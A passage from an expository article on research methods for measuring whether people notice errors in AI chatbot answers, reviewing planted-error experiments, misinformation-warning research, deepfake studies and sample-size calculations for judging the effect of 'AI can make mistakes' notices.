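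Reading time was no better as a measure of noticing. Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on an answer when they got it straight away and 55 seconds when they had answered questions first. The second group may have scrutinized the answers less, but they may also have read faster because they had just considered two of the three topics. They spent no longer on flawed answers than on sound ones, even though they later said they had noticed 40% of the errors. Even if they did notice them, average reading time might not show it, because some errors may take no extra time to notice, and readers who spot one may stop reading sooner, which would cancel out the slower reading of others.

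Liu and colleagues recorded much more detail, including scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of over three seconds. They used a computer to group similar stretches of behaviour, then looked for groups whose members had adopted an unusually large or small amount of the chatbot's misinformation. In the trip-planning task, heavy adopters copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while light adopters did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the article-summarising task, light adopters also tended to start by reading the task page.

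Some of these patterns of working with a chatbot might allow a system to intervene before the work is finished, but they don't show whether the person noticed an error. Someone who pastes a paragraph and then changes a word may have corrected a false fact or a clumsy phrase. Liu and colleagues also point out that a 15-minute limit could lead even people who don't trust the chatbot at all to copy from it hastily.

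A more direct way to learn what people are thinking is to have them think aloud as they work. When Liu and colleagues tried this in their pilots, unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervised ones found that talking added to their mental load. When asked to label their own actions afterwards, participants mostly restated what they had done. Thinking aloud is also a problem for studying spontaneous detection, because people who must put every reaction into words are likely to examine reactions they would otherwise have let pass.

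### Final decisions

Most studies measure what people finally do with the AI's answer. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of people using AI to complete tasks. All 18 examine reliance, six also examine verification, and only two examine skepticism. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a final decision is only an indirect sign of verification or skepticism, and that behavioural traces may be a more direct one.

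The consent form in the study by Liu and colleagues told the 77 participants that the purpose was "to understand interaction behaviors during engagement with LLM" (a large language model, such as the one behind the chatbot). It listed the mouse, keyboard and chat data that the researchers would collect, but did not mention misinformation. Because nobody asked participants to evaluate anything, this setup is closer to Ines's situation than the one created by Zheng and colleagues' instructions. However, the researchers also told participants to complete the tasks with the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously, or they might receive less than the full payment of $25. The instruction to use the chatbot may have made people reluctant to discard its answers.

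The researchers planted errors in three kinds of task. Participants ranked survival items, once with the chatbot and once without it. They summarised an article about sneezing, for which the chatbot supplied a version with 11 altered facts. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen using information that included 20 false details. The researchers set up the chatbot to repeat and justify its errors if challenged. Participants could search the web only when planning the trip.

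The chatbot's survival rankings were very poor. For the moon, it ranked a portable heating unit first, a box of matches third and the oxygen tanks eighth, while the experts ranked the oxygen first and the matches last. Participants' rankings were further from the experts' when they had the chatbot's help than when they worked alone, so at least some of its advice influenced them. But the score combines many separate decisions, so a participant could have rejected the advice about the matches and still moved the heater up the list.

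For the other two tasks, the researchers counted how many planted errors remained in the finished work. This measures how much misinformation people passed on, but an error can disappear without anyone noticing it. For example, the original article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, while the chatbot's version said cells. A summary that left out what sneezing flushes out would contain no error on that point, whether or not the participant had noticed the mistake. People who wrote short summaries can therefore seem better at noticing errors than they were.

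*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used right and wrong answers to individual questions, which avoids the problem of omissions. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to suggest a wrong answer. In an invented example of the same style, a notebook and a pen cost €11 together, and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, and hidden prompts made it give either correct or faulty help, chosen at random for each problem.

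Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. Compared with people working alone, they were 25 percentage points more accurate in the first experiment when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The paper interprets this pattern as a sign of the "cognitive surrender" mentioned in the previous section. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after it had erred.

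The 15-point drop reflects, on balance, people who would have solved the problem alone but got it wrong with help. In the terms of the previous section, they had the knowledge and did not use it. The drop does not include people who accepted a faulty answer but would have got the problem wrong anyway, so the share who missed the errors could be a good deal larger than 15%. It also does not show that 85% noticed the errors, because people who never opened the chatbot could not be misled by it.

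The design also leaves some doubt about whether participants were forewarned. They were free to use or ignore the chatbot, and the hidden prompts kept them from knowing which answers would be faulty, but both facts are compatible with a general warning that the chatbot sometimes errs. In the third experiment, participants were also paid for correct answers and received feedback on every item. Anyone who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot then had evidence that it could be wrong, which is more than a warning provides. Faulty help still reduced accuracy, which suggests that the effect does not depend on people being unaware that the chatbot can err. The exact wording of the instructions therefore matters less for this result than it would for a detection rate.

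### Asking afterwards

Questions after the task can reach the people who noticed an error and did nothing about it. They also invite hindsight. To gauge how much, one can set what participants in the clarifying-question experiment had written beside the acceptance rates given earlier, pooling both groups:

| What participants later said | Flawed answers | Had named the error in writing | Had left the flawed paragraph unchanged |
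|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the specific issue | 162 | 72% | 24% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 1% | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 4% | 92% |

In about 45 of the 162 cases where participants said they had noticed the error, they had not named it in writing at the time. Some probably had noticed it, since a person can see that a hotel is over budget and not care enough to complain. Others may have recognised the error only once it was explained. The data do not show how many belong to each group, so the 38% who named the error and the 50% who later claimed to have noticed it are better treated as a range than as competing estimates.

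The 4% in the bottom row is more surprising. In these four or five cases, people said they had noticed nothing, even though they had already described the error in a written request. Perhaps they had forgotten, or were clicking through the last page. So after-the-fact reports can also understate detection, though here they did so much less often than they may have overstated it.

Reports of mere suspicion deserve the least weight because they made so little difference to what people did. These participants may have had a real doubt that was too weak to act on, or they may have answered "suspected" to avoid admitting that they had missed an error. Counting them with the people who noticed raises the figure for the first group to 73%, but that figure doesn't measure what participants could identify or what they did.

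Zheng and colleagues asked only the most revealing kind of question. A researcher can learn more by starting with an open question and becoming more specific, with no chance for the participant to go back and change earlier replies. For Ines, the sequence might go like this:

1. "What did you think of the answer?"
2. "Is there anything in it that you would question or change?"
3. "Some answers in this study contained a mistake. Did yours, and if so, where?"
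4. "The last sentence was wrong, because cooler water cooks pasta more slowly. Had you noticed that?"

If she mentions the cooking time in reply to the first question, she almost certainly noticed it unprompted. The second question nudges her, so a correct reply is weaker evidence because she may have only just thought of it. The third forewarns her and asks her to search. Her reply no longer counts as spontaneous detection, but if she can find the error now, with the text in front of her, she had the knowledge to catch it earlier. If she can't, she may have lacked that knowledge. The fourth question adds only her own recollection, and a researcher who asks nothing else will not know whether she could have found the error herself.

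A researcher could also test how readily people claim to have noticed errors by asking some participants about a plausible mistake that was never in their text and counting how many remember seeing it. If 10% do, a similar share of the claims about real errors is probably unreliable too. The researcher would then have to tell these participants that the mistake was made up.

General questions about trust don't measure whether people notice errors, because a person can distrust a chatbot without having identified anything false in it. Liu and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system" on a seven-point scale. These statements also suggest that the system might be deceptive, so it matters when people read them. According to the main text, participants answered the questionnaire after all the tasks, but according to an appendix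 heading, they answered it after each one. If the appendix is right, participants completed only the first task before reading these statements.

### One clean observation per person

Once a researcher asks a participant about errors, all of that participant's later responses are forewarned. In the safest design, each participant therefore sees only one explanation and then answers the questions. This is expensive, which is why many studies instead show people a series of AI answers and save the questions until the end.

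When people review a series of answers, noticing one error warns them that there may be others. The physicians met four flawed drafts among 18, and a physician who caught the first may well have read the rest differently. Zheng and colleagues put an error in two answers out of three, a much higher rate than most users would tolerate. After every answer, they also showed a page where participants could mark what they wanted changed, so participants knew to expect it from the second scenario onwards. They rotated the order of the scenarios, and accounting for order did not change the results of their comparisons between conditions. That protects the comparisons, but detection on the second answer is still less reliably unprompted than detection on the first. Researchers who use a series can at least report detection on the first flawed answer separately.

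Other parts of the study can also forewarn participants. A consent form that describes "a study of errors in AI answers" does so, as does a chat window with the usual line about mistakes at the bottom. Unless the researcher removes both, her unwarned group has in fact been warned. The consent form must still describe what participants will do and what data the researcher will collect. The form that Liu and colleagues used does this accurately but doesn't mention the misinformation. Ethics boards approved their experiment and the one by Zheng and colleagues, so such omissions can be permitted. They are still an ethical drawback, because people agree to take part without knowing that the researcher intends to mislead them. Telling them that "we will explain the full purpose at the end" is more candid, but it may make them wonder what the researcher is hiding.

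After a study, researchers should correct any false explanations that participants read. This matters most when the false content could cause harm. A wrong return policy for imaginary earbuds is unlikely to harm anyone, and because the physicians were working in a simulation, no patient received their replies. But someone who relied on the chatbot's survival list in a real desert would be in danger, because it ranked two litres of 180-proof liquor first and a cosmetic mirror 13th, while the experts ranked the mirror first and the liquor 14th.

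Telling participants at the end that "some of the chatbot's information was incorrect" would not be enough. It would leave them suspicious of everything and unable to tell which parts to discard, much as a general forewarning does for people without the relevant knowledge. The correction has to identify each false claim and give the correct information. Zheng and colleagues did part of this in their last question, because they had to tell participants what was wrong before asking whether they had noticed it. Liu and colleagues planted far more errors, 11 about sneezing and 20 about Copenhagen, and their description of the procedure ends with the questionnaire. With that many errors, giving participants corrected copies of the article and the travel advice would be more practical than explaining each one. The correction must come after the last measurement, but participants, especially students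 at the same university, can still spoil the experiment by telling future participants about the errors.

### How many people a comparison needs

If each person contributes one yes or no, experiments quickly become large. Suppose a researcher expects 15% of unwarned readers to catch an error and wants to know whether a warning raises this to 30%. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These two choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the number of people in each condition:

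> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance at the two rates, and the last one is the square of the difference she hopes to detect. A slightly different version of the formula gives 121, so about 120 people per condition is a fair figure, or 240 for the whole comparison. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people. The same formula gives these approximate figures for other pairs of rates:

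| Detection rates to tell apart | People per condition |
|---|---|
| 15% and 30% | 120 |
| 15% and 25% | 250 |
| 15% and 20% | 900 |
| 30% and 38% | 550 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |

The fourth row gives the rates at which the two groups in the clarifying-question experiment named the planted error. Zheng and colleagues had 90 people in each group, each of whom saw two flawed answers. Two responses from one person provide less information than one response from each of two people, because someone who catches the first error is more likely to catch the second. Even responses from 180 different people in each group would have been far too few to detect an eight-point gap reliably. The non-significant result is therefore no evidence that clarifying questions leave error reporting unaffected, and the researchers say that a larger sample might reveal a smaller effect. The last row shows why they gave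 up on factual errors. If only one person in 20 catches an error, even a doubling of that rate is hard to detect.

These figures cover only the hit rate. To find out whether a warning improves discernment, the researcher also needs people who read a sound version of the explanation, with and without the warning. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 4% while the hit rate rose from 15% to 30%, she would need about 145 people in each of the four groups, or 580 in total. She should also recruit extra people to allow for unusable data. Zheng and colleagues excluded eight of 188 people for failing attention checks, and incomplete recordings left Liu and colleagues with usable logs from only 60 to 70 of their 77 participants, depending on the task.

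## What warnings do in research on memory and misinformation

Psychologists had studied warnings about false information for decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They warned eyewitnesses about misleading accounts, students about mistakes in short stories and, more recently, social media users about false news. Their experiments bear on whether a warning makes people better at telling true from false or only makes them doubt everything more. A hit rate alone cannot distinguish between these two effects.

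Warnings can make people more sceptical of false information in particular and of all information in general, and the balance between these effects varies a great deal. Warnings seem to be most selective when people have something to compare the false information with, such as their own memory of an event, and actually make the comparison. When people have little to compare it with, a warning tends to lower belief in true content as well as false. This is a generalisation from very different experiments, none of which set out to test it.

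### Warning people before or after

In a typical eyewitness experiment, people watch a car pass a stop sign. The researcher then introduces a false detail, perhaps by asking whether the car slowed down at the yield sign, and some people later remember a yield sign. The *misinformation effect* is the increase in errors compared with people who never received the false detail.

Greene, Flynn and Loftus found in 1982 that people who were warned just before reading a misleading account resisted its false details better. They also read the account more slowly, presumably because they were comparing it with what they had seen. A warning after the account did not help.

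Later research found more benefit from late warnings. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) examined only warnings given after the false information. Across 25 studies with 155 measured effects, such a warning cut the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size on average. Results varied widely, and the effect vanished in some studies but remained strong in others. A late warning can't change how a witness read the account, so it has to work at recall, by prompting her to ask whether she saw the yield sign or only read about it.

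It helps if a warning also tells people what to trust instead. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, researchers warned people that other people's reports could be inconsistent with the event, and told them to rely on their own memory. This made them less likely to endorse false details in a recognition test. According to the same paper, it is especially effective to tell people partway through the study what its real purpose is and that the researcher has deliberately misled them.

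Warnings given after misinformation also become less effective with delay. In experiments where people took a memory test before they read a misleading narrative, a warning immediately after the narrative helped them recover the original details, but a warning a day later did not. Warnings given before the misinformation seem to remain more effective when people are questioned repeatedly. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) describes research by Jessica Karanian and colleagues in which such a warning reduced errors even though the witnesses took repeated tests.

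None of this yet shows better discernment, because a warned witness might reject false details simply by rejecting more of what she read. This sometimes happens, and people warned about an account that contained nothing false can remember the event less accurately as a result, which is known as the *tainted truth effect*. But *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) provides evidence of a more selective response. The instructions it tested reduced the misinformation effect, made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right, and made people less overconfident when they felt most certain. If the instructions had only made people distrust everything, their confidence should have dropped, but it would not necessarily have tracked their accuracy any better.

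### How much the warning explains

People who learn that information is false often keep using it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. One study tested whether warnings prevent this by having 125 psychology students read a made-up report of a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people on their way back to their nursing home. For four of the five groups, a later message corrected this. The students then answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out of the minibus. They could answer by mentioning old age or by thinking of another reason.

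One group had read beforehand that facts are sometimes reported before anyone has double-checked them. This general warning had no effect beyond that of the correction alone. Another group had read an explanation of the continued influence effect itself, with two examples. This warning cut references to old age by more than half, but did not eliminate them, in answers to the questions that usually produced most of them. The warned students wrote as much as those who saw only the correction, and memory for the rest of the report was similar in all the groups. The detailed warning therefore seems to have made students rely less on the false detail without making them distrust the whole report.

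These students had a great advantage over Ines because the report told them which detail was wrong. The warning only had to make them act on the correction. A reader of a flawed explanation usually gets no correction, so a warning also has to help her find the error.

An experiment by Kamas and colleagues comes closer to her situation. They printed the critical word in capitals in some of their questions, such as "MOSES" in the question about the ark. They told some of their 36 participants that the capitals might help them decide whether a question was distorted, and didn't mention the capitals to the others. Both groups did about equally well, so if the capitals drew people's attention to the right word, knowing the reason for them added little. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and everyone already knew that some questions were distorted.

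### Learning errors from stories

In one respect, research on fiction is a better guide to explanations than eyewitness research, because readers pick up general knowledge from stories and use it elsewhere. Researchers plant errors in a story, such as a character's remark that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers later take a general knowledge test that includes a question about the Russian capital. Because readers aren't asked whether the story was accurate, the test measures whether the error has influenced their answers. Asking Ines later how long to boil pasta in the mountains would be a similar test.

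In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students about errors in the stories did not make them repeat fewer of those errors on the test. Simplifying the prose did not help either, although it should have left warned readers more attention for checking. Students repeated fewer errors, but still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed one while reading. This task gave them a goal and reminded them of it throughout the story, whereas they could forget a warning after the first page.

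Extra reading time alone does not seem to protect people from misinformation. When researchers in a later experiment presented a story more slowly, readers repeated more of its errors. Reading slowly probably helped warned eyewitnesses because they used the time to compare the account with the event they had recently seen. A reader absorbed in a story may instead spend the extra time taking it in.

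Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, tried to make checking easier by printing some of the phrases that needed checking in red. Readers then only had to decide whether those claims were correct. Yet they were more likely to give a false claim as an answer later if it had been printed in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact. The red print had already marked the claims, so Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers went wrong by not judging whether they were correct.

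Red print may have made the false claims more memorable without making anyone reject them. This would also explain why capital letters helped people detect distorted questions while red letters increased the use of story errors. The people who saw capitals had to answer each question or say that it couldn't be answered, so they could hardly avoid judging it. If the same thing happens with AI explanations, highlighting doubtful sentences without giving readers anything to do about them could help readers learn the errors.

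### Doubt that spreads to true content

Kamas and colleagues had participants study true facts, sometimes with a word in capitals, before answering questions. Participants later rejected 75% of the distorted questions when they had read that "NOAH" took two animals of each kind, and 63% when the capitals had been on "TWO". Their measured sensitivity hardly differed, so the researchers thought that capitalizing "NOAH" had only made people more willing to call questions distorted.

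That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The difference in willingness was not statistically significant either, and participants wrongly rejected only 4% of sound questions in one case and 3% in the other. Because every participant in these experiments was warned, the results can show only how hard it is to improve on a warning, not what effect the warning had.

Research on news and video gives clearer evidence of doubt spreading. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, cite work by Clayton and colleagues (2020) as evidence that general warnings about misinformation can reduce trust in true headlines as well as false ones. They also describe an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) on *deepfakes*, fake videos made with AI that look real. A general statement that such videos exist made people more likely to disbelieve the accompanying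 clips, whether or not they were real.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested several common ways of fighting misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, which were fact-checks, tips for judging news or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the group. All participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. The table gives the American results as changes from the control group. Discernment is the gap between people's ratings of the true and false statements.

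| What people saw (United States) | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | Improved |
| Fact-checks stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change | Improved |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 | No clear change |
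| News about misinformation, noting that it is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 | No clear change |
| News about misinformation, without that note | −0.14 | −0.13 | No clear change |

In the United States, only the fact-checks clearly improved participants' ability to tell true statements from false ones. In Poland, none of the posts clearly improved it. Four of the six kinds of post lowered Polish participants' belief in true statements, and news coverage without the reassuring note made them worse at telling true from false. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a statistically significant effect on belief in true or false statements.

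The tips for spotting fake news are the nearest thing here to a general forewarning, though they also advised people how to judge a story. They look fairly harmless in the American results, but their benefit was small, with an uncertainty range that almost reached zero. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. The researchers later amended their competing interests statement in an *Author Correction* (2024) to disclose funding from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and one author's commercial affiliation.

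### What a false alarm costs

The harm done when people lose some belief in true content depends on *error prevalence*, the share of explanations a person sees that contain an error. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. A small rise in general scepticism could therefore do more harm than a similar fall in false beliefs does good.

Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how likely a video is to be fake if a viewer thinks it is. For explanations, the equivalent formula is:

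> share of flagged explanations that are flawed = (hit rate × error prevalence) ÷ (hit rate × error prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − error prevalence))

The invented readers from the first section show what this means. The warned ones had almost the same discernment as the unwarned ones but flagged far more explanations of both kinds. Suppose each group reads 1,000 explanations, of which 100 contain an error:

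| Readers (invented figures) | Errors caught | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 20 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 36% |
| Warned | 45 of 100 | 252 of 900 | 15% |

With the warning, readers catch 25 more errors but raise 216 more false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile if a false alarm only makes Ines glance at the pasta packet, but not if it makes somebody ignore sound medical advice. If half of the explanations were flawed, 62% of the warned readers' flags would be right, so the same suspicion would be far more useful. If readers flagged flawed and sound explanations equally often, a flag's chance of being right would equal the prevalence of flaws, so flags would not help identify which explanations were flawed.

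### One deepfake among five videos

Lewis and colleagues also compared warned and unwarned viewers in an experiment with 1,080 participants in the United Kingdom. Everyone first watched a one-minute excerpt from an interview with the actor Tom Cruise, so that even people who didn't know him would know roughly how he looks and speaks. They then watched five more clips. One group saw only authentic clips. The other two groups saw four of those clips and a well-made deepfake of Cruise, which was shown fourth.

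The researchers warned only one of these two groups. They explained what deepfakes are and said that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake, which makes this a specific forewarning because it gives a minimum number. The groups also answered different questions after watching:

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned, authentic clips only | Was anything out of the ordinary? | 34.1% said yes |
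| Unwarned, one deepfake | Was anything out of the ordinary? | 32.9% said yes |
| Warned, one deepfake | Which videos are deepfakes? | 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else |

About a third of the people who saw the deepfake reported something odd (second row), but people who had seen no fake did so just as often (first row). The deepfake did not detectably increase the reports, and the margin of error makes an increase of more than about six percentage points unlikely. When asked which video had seemed odd, both groups most often named the second clip, which was authentic. The group that saw the deepfake named it next most often, so a few viewers may well have noticed something.

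Viewers who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 points more likely to report something odd, after allowing for age and other differences, and younger viewers also reported more. But neither group was clearly better at distinguishing the set with a deepfake from the set without one. Prior awareness thus seems to have acted much like a general warning, raising suspicion without noticeably improving detection. In the warned group, prior awareness made no difference to success, and older people did slightly better.

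The 32.9% and 21.6% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the warning made detection worse. The first counts any report of oddity, even about an authentic clip, while the second counts only people who classified all five videos correctly. Even someone who classifies 65% of individual videos correctly, roughly the accuracy of the best detection software at the time, would get all five right only 12% of the time if each judgment were independent.

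The hit rate for the warned viewers should count everyone who chose the deepfake, whether or not they also chose other videos. About 45% of the warned viewers chose more than one video, and the published figures don't show how many of those viewers chose the deepfake, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 22% to 67%. Among the unwarned viewers it was below 33%, because some of those who reported something odd named only other clips. The warning may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all.

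False alarms were common. The other 78.4% of warned viewers each picked at least one authentic video. Lewis and colleagues take the fact that many viewers chose more than one video as a sign that the warning made them doubt the real ones. It may have, but the question also contributed. People who had just read that there was at least one deepfake had to pick something, and a single random pick would have been an authentic video four times out of five. Those who chose only one video were right 39.3% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. To separate the effects of the warning and the question, the researchers would have needed to ask everybody the same question and include a warned group that saw only authentic clips, with a warning that did not state that a fake was present.

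### Labels on particular items

Some warnings lower belief in false content while reducing belief in true content much less. Lewis and colleagues note that specific warnings can avoid some of the loss of trust that general warnings cause, citing Clayton and colleagues, who compared general warnings with fact-check tags on false stories. In a 2023 review of research on such labels, Martel and Rand judged them widely effective.

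This evidence does not contradict the findings about general warnings, because a label on a specific story requires less of the reader. If a headline is labelled "This story is false", somebody else has already found the problem, and the reader only has to believe the label, which she can do without knowing anything about the subject. After a general warning that "Some stories are false", she still has to find the problem herself, so people would be expected to discern better with labels. Lewis and colleagues similarly suggest that labels on videos will have to rely on viewers' trust in whoever checked the videos, since most viewers in their study could not pick out the deepfake even after a warning.

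Labelling some stories can also mislead readers about the unlabelled ones. Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire* describes research by Rand's team in which younger participants seemed more likely to treat an unlabelled story as endorsed. If fact-checkers have labelled only half of the false stories, these readers may come to believe the other half more.

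A fact-check label on an AI explanation would have to identify the wrong sentence, and anyone who could reliably do that could usually correct the sentence instead. The familiar notice that an assistant can make mistakes doesn't identify a wrong sentence, so we can infer little about its effect from the success of fact-check labels.

### From headlines and witnesses to explanations

When a warning makes an eyewitness distrust an account of an event, she can go back to her own memory of it. Someone learning from an explanation may have nothing else to go back to. If Ines hears next week that the cooking advice contained an error, she can correct what she learned only if she already knew something about altitude or is willing to look it up. The late warnings that work in eyewitness research are therefore likely to help readers with prior knowledge too, but to help beginners much less.

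Another difference is that a headline usually makes a single claim about an event the reader did not witness, and she can seldom test it by reasoning. An explanation gives reasons, which she can sometimes check against each other. The pasta text, for example, says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. A warned reader who asks what cooler water does to pasta has a fair chance of finding the mistake without any other source. In this respect, a warning could help more with an explanation than with a headline. But the true sentences in an explanation also make the false one fit in better, and experiments with isolated headlines don't include that effect.

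Political news also differs from AI explanations because people often have a side in it and may already distrust the politician or newspaper behind a claim. In the experiments by Hoes and colleagues, people with more interest in politics were less sceptical of the true statements in both the United States and Poland. Readers are unlikely to have such loyalties about boiling points, so even if they also lose some belief in true explanations, the loss may not be the same size as it was for true news.

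Length also matters, because a headline usually gives readers one claim to doubt, while an explanation may contain 20 sentences, any of which can arouse suspicion. If a warned reader wrongly doubts only 2% of sound sentences, and each doubt is independent of the others, she will doubt at least one sentence in about a third of sound 20-sentence explanations. Researchers who record a single verdict for the whole explanation would count each of these as a false alarm. They would need to ask which sentence seemed wrong to find out whether the warning had made her generally distrustful or only slightly suspicious.

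The reader's purpose is probably the biggest difference. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, people told to concentrate on understanding a text caught misspellings about 10 percentage points less often than people told to look for them. People told to do both caught as many as those who only searched, so trying to understand the text apparently didn't hinder finding errors when that was also a goal. However, false claims may not be visible on the page the way misspellings are, and readers might find it harder to learn from a claim while also questioning it.

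Headline experiments usually give people a goal of that kind, with or without a warning. Hoes and colleagues asked the control group to rate the accuracy of every statement too, so even that group was doing a directed search. The comparison therefore measures what an intervention adds when people have already been asked for a verdict, and nobody asks Ines for one. The story experiments are closer to her situation because readers later had to answer factual questions, not give an opinion of the story. A general warning before the story did not reduce their use of its errors.

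## General warnings that AI can make mistakes

Research on stories and news gives little reason to expect the warning "AI answers can contain mistakes" to help much, but that research did not test the warning on AI output. A few experiments since 2024 have, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a warning helped people spot invented facts. In another, it made no detectable difference to medical students' diagnoses. In a third, it led schoolchildren to ask a maths tutor for more hints, although the tutor never made a mistake. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments measured, what their unwarned groups already knew, and whether there was an error that anyone could have caught.

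### Invented facts in chatbot answers

The most encouraging result comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 419 people read 18 question-and-answer texts written by GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Twelve of the answers contained minor or major fabrications. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and could also like, dislike or share it. Some saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate.

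| Share of fabrications detected | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fabrications | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrications | 48.4% | 57.4% |

If the 12 flawed answers were split evenly between minor and major fabrications, the warning helped the average person catch about one more error per session. Warned readers still missed two thirds of the minor fabrications and more than two fifths of the major ones.

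The warning did not significantly change ratings of the sound answers. It therefore seems better than the general warnings about news that lowered belief in true statements, and the result suggests that discernment improved. But a small rise in suspicion of sound answers could have gone undetected. If warned readers had wrongly flagged 6.5 percentage points more of the sound answers, they would have been no better than unwarned readers at telling sound answers from minor fabrications.

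Participants' other reactions changed less. Warned readers clicked "dislike" more often, but they liked and shared about as much as before. Sharing is the closest of these reactions to reliance, because it passes the answer on to somebody else. People may have become more critical of the answers without becoming more careful about spreading them. But clicking "share" in an experiment sends nothing to anybody, so it is a weak test of what people would share with their friends.

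### A control group with reasons to doubt

The people in the unwarned group had several reasons to suspect errors, so the 25.3% in the table doesn't measure how often people notice minor fabrications when nobody has mentioned errors.

The participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so they were deliberately looking for errors. After six answers, the average participant had read four flawed ones. Anyone who had caught even one or two of these knew more about the risk than a general warning would have told them.

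The researchers may also have warned them outright. Nahar and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they told participants the texts could include hallucinations, the usual term for content that an AI system has made up, and that participants gave their consent before the experiment began. They don't specify when they told participants about the hallucinations. If they did so in the consent form, the unwarned group had received a general forewarning, and the experiment compared one warning with two. If they did so only at the end, the unwarned group had no forewarning from the researchers but was still searching, so its detection wasn't spontaneous in either case.

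A control group that has received part of the treatment is *contaminated*. Contamination usually makes a treatment look weaker than it is, since the two groups differ less than the researchers intended. One might conclude that a warning would help Ines by more than 6.5 or 9 points, because she would be hearing about errors for the first time.

The opposite is just as plausible. Participants who must rate every answer have 18 occasions to use the warning, whereas Ines has none unless she creates one. The readers of stories in the previous section were also warned, but the warning didn't help them until they also had to press a key whenever they noticed an error. The warning in this experiment may have worked only because participants repeatedly had to make the judgment it was meant to improve.

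Analyzing only the first answer each person read would remove one source of contamination, the errors seen in earlier answers, but it would require many more people than the 419 Nahar and colleagues had in total. By the formula given earlier for comparing two rates, with one answer per person, detecting a rise from 25.3% to 31.8% would require about 750 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 48.4% to 57.4% would require about 480 in each.

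### Medical students and a second opinion

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to read three descriptions of patients and choose between two diagnoses for each. The students then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. A random half saw the notice prominently displayed with the feedback. Everyone could then change their diagnosis.

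Students changed it in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The title's "fail" fits those two figures, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The margin of error runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds of changing without the notice. Given the 15.3% baseline, that means a rate of very roughly 8% to 32% with the notice.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the notice could hardly lower students' opinion of ChatGPT's advice because it was already low. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice.

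This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison behind it is shaky. These medical students could only keep their diagnosis or switch, so each case must have scored 0 or 1, and the average weight is little more than the share of cases in which a student switched. Studies of advice often ask for numerical estimates instead, which people can move partway toward the advice. Someone mildly persuaded by the advice would count as giving it some weight in those studies but none in this one.

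A more basic limitation is that the advice wasn't wrong. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so that the feedback would always be arguable. That suits a study of how credible students find ChatGPT, but it leaves no error to detect, so whether students switched diagnoses doesn't show whether they could spot a mistake. The trial therefore shows that the notice did not make students noticeably more dismissive of a defensible second opinion, which is, in a way, how a good warning should work.

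The notice may have led some students to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT, without changing how often they took its advice. Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice explained their disagreement, compared with 51% of those without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Right advice and wrong advice

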